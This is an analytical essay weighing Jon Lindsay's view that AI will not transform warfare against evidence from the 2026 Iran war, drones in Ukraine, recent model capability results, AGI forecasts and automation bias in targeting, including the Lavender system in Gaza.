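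Shanahan said that Iran had decided at the start to give up the conventional fight, which it knew it would lose and did lose almost at once. Instead, it waged an economic war with thousands of cheap drones, which had no AI as far as he could tell. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said that early barrages hit places such as hotels in Israel and the Gulf states. Iran then attacked the tanker aircraft, radars and communications that American air power depends on, as well as Gulf oil and gas. It damaged Qatar's liquefied gas plants badly enough to set back production, probably for years.

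An Iranian drone also hit an Amazon data centre, and Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) reports that Iran directly threatened the offices and staff of American AI companies. These actions fit Lindsay's prediction that the inputs to AI would become contested.

The political results have been poor for both countries. In June the two governments reached a preliminary agreement that left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz, sending oil prices tumbling*, Reuters). It soon collapsed. The Week's *Iran’s Hormuz gamble puts Trump between escalation and capitulation* (2026) blames the agreement's vague terms, which did not stop Iran from striking ships on a new route through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States restored its naval blockade. By August Iran was demanding compensation, an end to sanctions and the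 withdrawal of American troops, and seemed to be counting on high energy prices to hurt President Trump's party in the November midterm elections.

The American blockade has hurt Iran badly. MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Stalemate Worsens As US, Iran Refuse to Back Down* (2026) reported in September that the blockade had cut off all of Iran's oil exports, the country's main source of revenue, and that senior Iranian sources found the pressure increasingly hard to withstand. It also said that six months of conflict had failed to win the concessions Washington wanted. In mid-November, Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) still described the talks as frozen. For early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported stalled talks, occasional exchanges of strikes, an American blockade, and an Iranian claim to control the strait.

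The strikes shifted the balance in the sense that Iran is a much weaker military power than it was in February, but they have not given the United States the settlement it wanted. Iran avoided direct battle, widened the war, targeted civilians and dragged the fighting out, all of which Lindsay had listed in his 2023 paper as things an opponent might do against an automated army.

But weak states have long fought strong ones this way, and Iran would have had good reason to do so against an air force with no AI. The war offers even less support for the argument about resolve. The United States risked its own people throughout, and as late as 4 December an American pilot had to eject from an F-16 over the strait. Iran seems to have attacked shipping and energy because high prices hurt, and nothing suggests it was trying to learn how many casualties Americans would accept.

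Arquilla explains the outcome more simply, arguing that bombing a country's homeland rarely wins a war on its own. American bombers flattened North Korean cities, but the war ended in a draw. They dropped more on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, and the United States still lost there. In his view, AI sped up a strategy that was unlikely to work. Shanahan similarly asked what a thousand targets a day was meant to achieve, when ten might be enough if they were the right ones to bring down the regime.

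There are other possible explanations. *Iran, AI, and the Death of Traditional Warfare* (2026), a podcast episode from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, discusses strategic miscalculation and munitions shortages. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* blames an obsolete American military, which it compares to Russia's in Ukraine. This last explanation lets proponents credit AI when a war goes well and blame the generals when it doesn't. Proponents who accept it also concede a good deal to Lindsay, who has always said that the organization around the technology matters more than the technology. They and Lindsay still disagree about whether AI would give a reformed military the decisive advantage, and the Iran war can't settle that.

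These explanations are all compatible, and according to each of them, better targeting was not enough. That counts against the strong form of the input theory. It doesn't show how much AI contributed, because nobody knows how the same campaign would have gone without it.

### Drones and attrition in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have huge numbers of drones and are adding AI to them. Arquilla reports that a Ukrainian operator may guide several drones to the battle area and pick out targets before AI takes over for the final attack. AI can also finish the attack when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Feldstein put the number at five to ten drones per operator and knew of no true AI-enabled swarm anywhere.

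Lindsay wrote in 2024 that drones had made the war in Ukraine more of a contest of endurance, and the evidence since mostly supports this. According to Arquilla, Russian troops have been gaining less ground per day than the British did on the Somme in 1916. Neither side can easily keep an advantage to itself. Feldstein described factories in Shenzhen that host Ukrainian and Russian buyers in turn and sell drone parts to both.

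But Arquilla sees the same facts as a transformation in military affairs, and he has a point. AI drones are helping a smaller army hold off a much larger one, and for a country trying to survive, a stalemate is a political result worth having. Jamming was also the kind of adaptation Lindsay expects from an enemy, and AI countered it. The war in Ukraine is better evidence for Lindsay's view that AI won't bring quick victories than for the idea that AI leaves the balance of power unchanged.

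### Spies, police and dissidents

Lindsay expects AI to matter more in covert conflict and domestic repression than in major battles, where he thinks most people look for its effects. He presents this as speculation, but it follows from his theory. AI works best where institutions are strong, and war between states breaks institutions down. Espionage, sabotage and hacking take place within institutions, on networks and in markets that both sides keep using.

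Authoritarian governments have even better conditions for using AI. They already run surveillance and censorship systems, few privacy laws limit what they can collect, and their leaders agree that they want to stay in power. Lindsay expects AI to make such governments better at finding subversives, "real or imagined". He thinks democracies will also be tempted to use AI this way.

The forecast is more convincing about repression than about spying. A foreign intelligence service is a capable enemy skilled in deception, so Lindsay's argument about adaptation should apply fully to it. He is unsure whether AI will make covert conflict more effective or only more complicated. Ordinary citizens can adapt too, by leaving their phones at home or speaking in code, but they have less money and training than spies and can't move the contest to another country. If nobody can hold the police to account,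 they can also tolerate many more mistakes than a court would. Lindsay says an international agreement on robots in battle would be tragic if it came alone, and such an agreement would not address spying or repression.

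## Whether AI can take over military judgment

Lindsay expects armed forces that use AI to depend more on people because he expects people to keep making the judgments. If machines could judge too, making prediction easier would no longer make human work more valuable, and an enemy would gain less by forcing hard choices on an automated army. Lindsay defends his premise that people will keep making the judgments in his November 2025 essay, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, which is rude about AGI forecasts.

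### Computers with nothing at stake

Lindsay's main argument comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Haugeland was discussing programs meant to understand ordinary language. He thought that following even a simple story requires a sense of why its events matter to the people in it, and that only a being with something of its own at stake could have that sense. Lindsay thinks Haugeland's criticism still applies to language models, which in his view cannot make the kind of moral or institutional commitments that people in a war are prepared to kill and die for.

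Lindsay then applies the point to the military decision cycle. Machines can now observe, predict and act, but someone still has to supply the goals, values and norms that guide the cycle. He considers this as much a human job as it was in the Bronze Age.

Lindsay also accuses AGI forecasters of contradicting themselves. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. They call AI both a future "key determinant of order" and an "unselectively destabilizing force". They expect leaders to lose faith in their best intelligence, yet they expect machines to kill with very little uncertainty. In logic, a contradiction lets you prove anything, and Lindsay thinks AGI forecasts get their dramatic conclusions in this way.

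The statements Lindsay quotes aren't contradictions of that kind, though. A drone can drop a bomb precisely while forged videos leave a president unsure whom to bomb. In Lindsay's own bargaining model, AI makes war more likely under some assumptions and less likely under others, a result he calls indeterminate. It would be fair to complain, more mildly, that a forecast allowing for both order and chaos gives a defence ministry very little to plan for.

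### Three meanings of judgment

In Lindsay's economic work, judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters. The 2025 essay uses the word much more broadly, and its meaning there can be divided into three abilities. The first is choosing ends, or deciding what a war is for and what losses are acceptable. The second is working out means, or deciding what those ends require in a situation nobody planned for. The third is answering for a choice, or being the person whom a court, a parliament or a bereaved family can hold responsible.

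Suppose a government orders an admiral to keep a strait open without widening the war. The government has chosen the goals, but when a fishing boat that may be full of explosives heads for a tanker, the admiral has to work out what the order requires. If she sinks the boat and it was carrying only fish, she is accountable for that decision.

Haugeland's argument applies best to accountability for a choice. A court can't punish a machine that has nothing to lose. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't prevent anyone from handing the decision to a machine. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College drew this distinction between "should not" and "cannot" in 2024.

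Choosing ends is also fairly safe from AI. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He uses the example of designing the best national health system. Intelligence alone can't settle who ought to get how much, because that depends on which standard of fairness people adopt. War aims are similar. If one party wants to punish an enemy and another wants cheap oil, there is no correct compromise for a machine to discover. A government could accept a machine's proposed compromise, but that would be a political choice.

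Lindsay's argument gives the least reason to think that humans must keep working out the means to a goal. A chess program beats every human player without caring whether it wins. Lindsay could reply that a commander, unlike a chess player, first has to notice what is relevant, and that noticing requires caring. If so, machines should do badly at long, messy tasks with no list of legal moves. Much of Lindsay's case depends on this reply, because few officers ever choose a war aim but all of them have to interpret orders.

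### What models could do by late 2026

In the essay, Lindsay describes language models as "bullshit machines". He takes the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. Lindsay writes that a model produces words that plausibly follow the prompt, and that it will produce an argument that superintelligence is inevitable or nonsense, depending on what the user asks for.

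This is out of date for work that someone can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. To finish a job that takes a person more than three working days, a model has to choose an approach, notice when it is failing and try something else. In October 2026 OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding").

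A machine that produced only plausible text would make little progress on either task. Developers now reward models for answers that pass a check, so a model can learn to answer correctly without any concern for the truth. Lindsay's description of AI as a way to fill in missing data is also dated, because these models plan and act as well.

Forecasting is closer to what a military staff does. AFP's "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" reports a statistical tie in a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Lindsay can reply that forecasting is prediction, which he always assigned to machines. But he and Goldfarb expected machines to struggle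 where past cases are few, and many forecasting questions concern events that happen only once. The contests are still easier than war because someone else has chosen the questions and no enemy is trying to fool the forecasters.

Models do worse when they have to decide for themselves what matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

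The research group Epoch AI tests AI models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65 percent on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered six models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which an intelligence officer must do to summarize a thousand reports on one page.

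*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap in internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the tasks predicted from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models managed in the company's own work, and 41 times as long as those Google's models managed at Google.

Lindsay is right, for now, about much of the messy work of fitting means to ends, but his explanation, that AI doesn't care, looks doubtful. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it a year ago, and the models are unlikely to have started caring in that time. Differences in feedback explain the pattern better, because developers can train a model quickly when a computer can check its answers, and much more slowly when people need months to find out whether an idea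 was any good.

Lindsay himself argues that war gives slow and confusing feedback, since wars are rare and data is scarce. His premise would be stronger if he based it on this instead of the claim about caring. It would also be less permanent, because models might transfer skills from checkable tasks to other work, or simulated wars might become good enough to learn from. Fearon is sceptical about simulations because they rest on many assumptions and nobody has real data to test them against.

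The models' progress doesn't affect Lindsay's point about commitment, because even a model that can work on a problem for three days has no career, comrades or country to lose.

### Forecasts of AGI and of a crash

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They use the term for AI good enough that, roughly, a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They had shortened their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Their group, the AI Futures Project, also wrote the "AI 2027" scenario,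 which Lindsay dismisses as science fiction.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. In its June 2026 report, "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert answered 2050. Even that is far from Lindsay's view, because someone whose best guess is 2050 would normally see a fair chance of it happening before 2041. Putting that chance close to zero would require great confidence that something will prevent it, and Haugeland's argument can't support that much confidence about AI's performance.

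Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. If AGI must include moral commitment, Lindsay's forecast could stay correct while machines took over most of the work in a headquarters, and an army would care more about that change than about whether the machines counted as AGI.

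Lindsay's warning of a crash is harder to judge. He wrote in 2025 that AI was probably in the mania phase of a bubble, and that a rapid retreat from it could set off a financial crisis more dangerous than any intelligence explosion. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic made what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week but by 4 December stood about 45 percent above it. This doesn't refute Lindsay, because he allowed a few years for the crash and enormous share offerings are common near the top of a bubble. A crash also would not show that AI doesn't work, since many internet companies failed after 2000 and people kept using the internet.

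### Superintelligence as a weapon

Lindsay's forecast could be wrong, and one country could build superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that this country would completely dominate the others. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military invention into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition was, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and perhaps even a lead of months.

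He extends this to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through.

Lindsay's argument about judgment doesn't rebut Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which machines win the war by inventing better weapons, so people can still choose the goals and take responsibility for them. Lindsay needs other arguments against it, and two political scientists offer some.

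Fearon argues that a country facing a perfect missile shield would stop relying on missiles. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities along existing drug-smuggling routes. It could also disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, or have a general choose between plans by a private coin toss, which no intelligence could predict. A first strike would need an enormous number of things to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse, which was also Parnas's objection to the missile shield. A brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until people have built the factories and settled thousands of small disputes about how to use it.

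Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that competition limits what any genius can do. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that the French and British could have seen through in time to cut off the attacking army. Weisiger writes that AGI might find the best gamble available, but it would still be a gamble. Against a well-prepared defence, an attacker would suffer heavy losses even on the route that minimized them.

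These are good answers to a lead of a few months. They are weaker against a lead equivalent to several decades, because Aschenbrenner's machines might also detect the smuggled bombs. Fearon considers that possibility and replies only, "That would really be something." He compares such speculation to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go, because anyone can attribute another power to superintelligence.

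Human judgment matters even in Aschenbrenner's scenario, and a leader could judge badly. A leader who ordered a disarming strike would have to be sure that it would destroy every weapon that mattered, and the only assurance would come from a machine that nobody had tested at this task. The leader would have to decide how many of the country's own cities to risk on that assurance. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that beliefs about AGI can make leaders attack whether or not the beliefs are true. Lindsay likewise lists "miscalculation based on great expectations for AI" among the dangers he takes seriously.

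### Judgment in name only

People can also stop exercising judgment long before machines are able to replace them. An officer, for example, may approve every strike without assessing any of them.

Automation bias is one way this can happen. Suppose software is right about 95 of every 100 targets and an officer reviews 200 a day. About ten will be wrong, but the officer doesn't know which ten. Careful checking usually finds no error, and it delays everyone waiting. After a few weeks most people would check less carefully, and they could justify it by the software's good record.

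Time pressure makes this worse. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an enemy missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give each member of a 20-person cell little more than a minute per decision. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the RAND collection, fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than anyone can follow. Relying too heavily on AI recommendations could cause such a war even if people formally gave every order.

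Loss of skill takes longer. Analysts learn what matters in an image partly by looking at thousands of dull ones, and software now does much of the looking. Lindsay himself expects officers and policymakers who depend too much on AI to become less literate, and he writes that "thinking machines produce unthinking people". This is a problem for his economic argument, because cheaper prediction may raise the demand for good judgment but doesn't train anyone to exercise it. If armed forces cut the jobs in which people used to learn, judgment could become both more valuable and scarcer.

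Lindsay replies that organizations explain more than automation bias does, and he uses Gaza as his example. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant early in the war. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

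If Abraham's account is right, it supports Lindsay's main point. Someone in command decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable and allowed such brief checks. An officer working under those rules is not necessarily biased towards the machine. A different army could use the same software but spend an hour on each name and refuse to strike a family home.

The account also supports his critics, because nobody can judge much in 20 seconds. Senior commanders made real decisions about goals, but the review of each target was close to a formality. That fits what Goldfarb and Lindsay say about rules that move judgment to the top of an organization, but it means an army can depend on human judgment while very few of its people exercise any. It also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake, because the reviewing officer can point to the rule and the software, and the commander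 who made the rule never saw the target's name.
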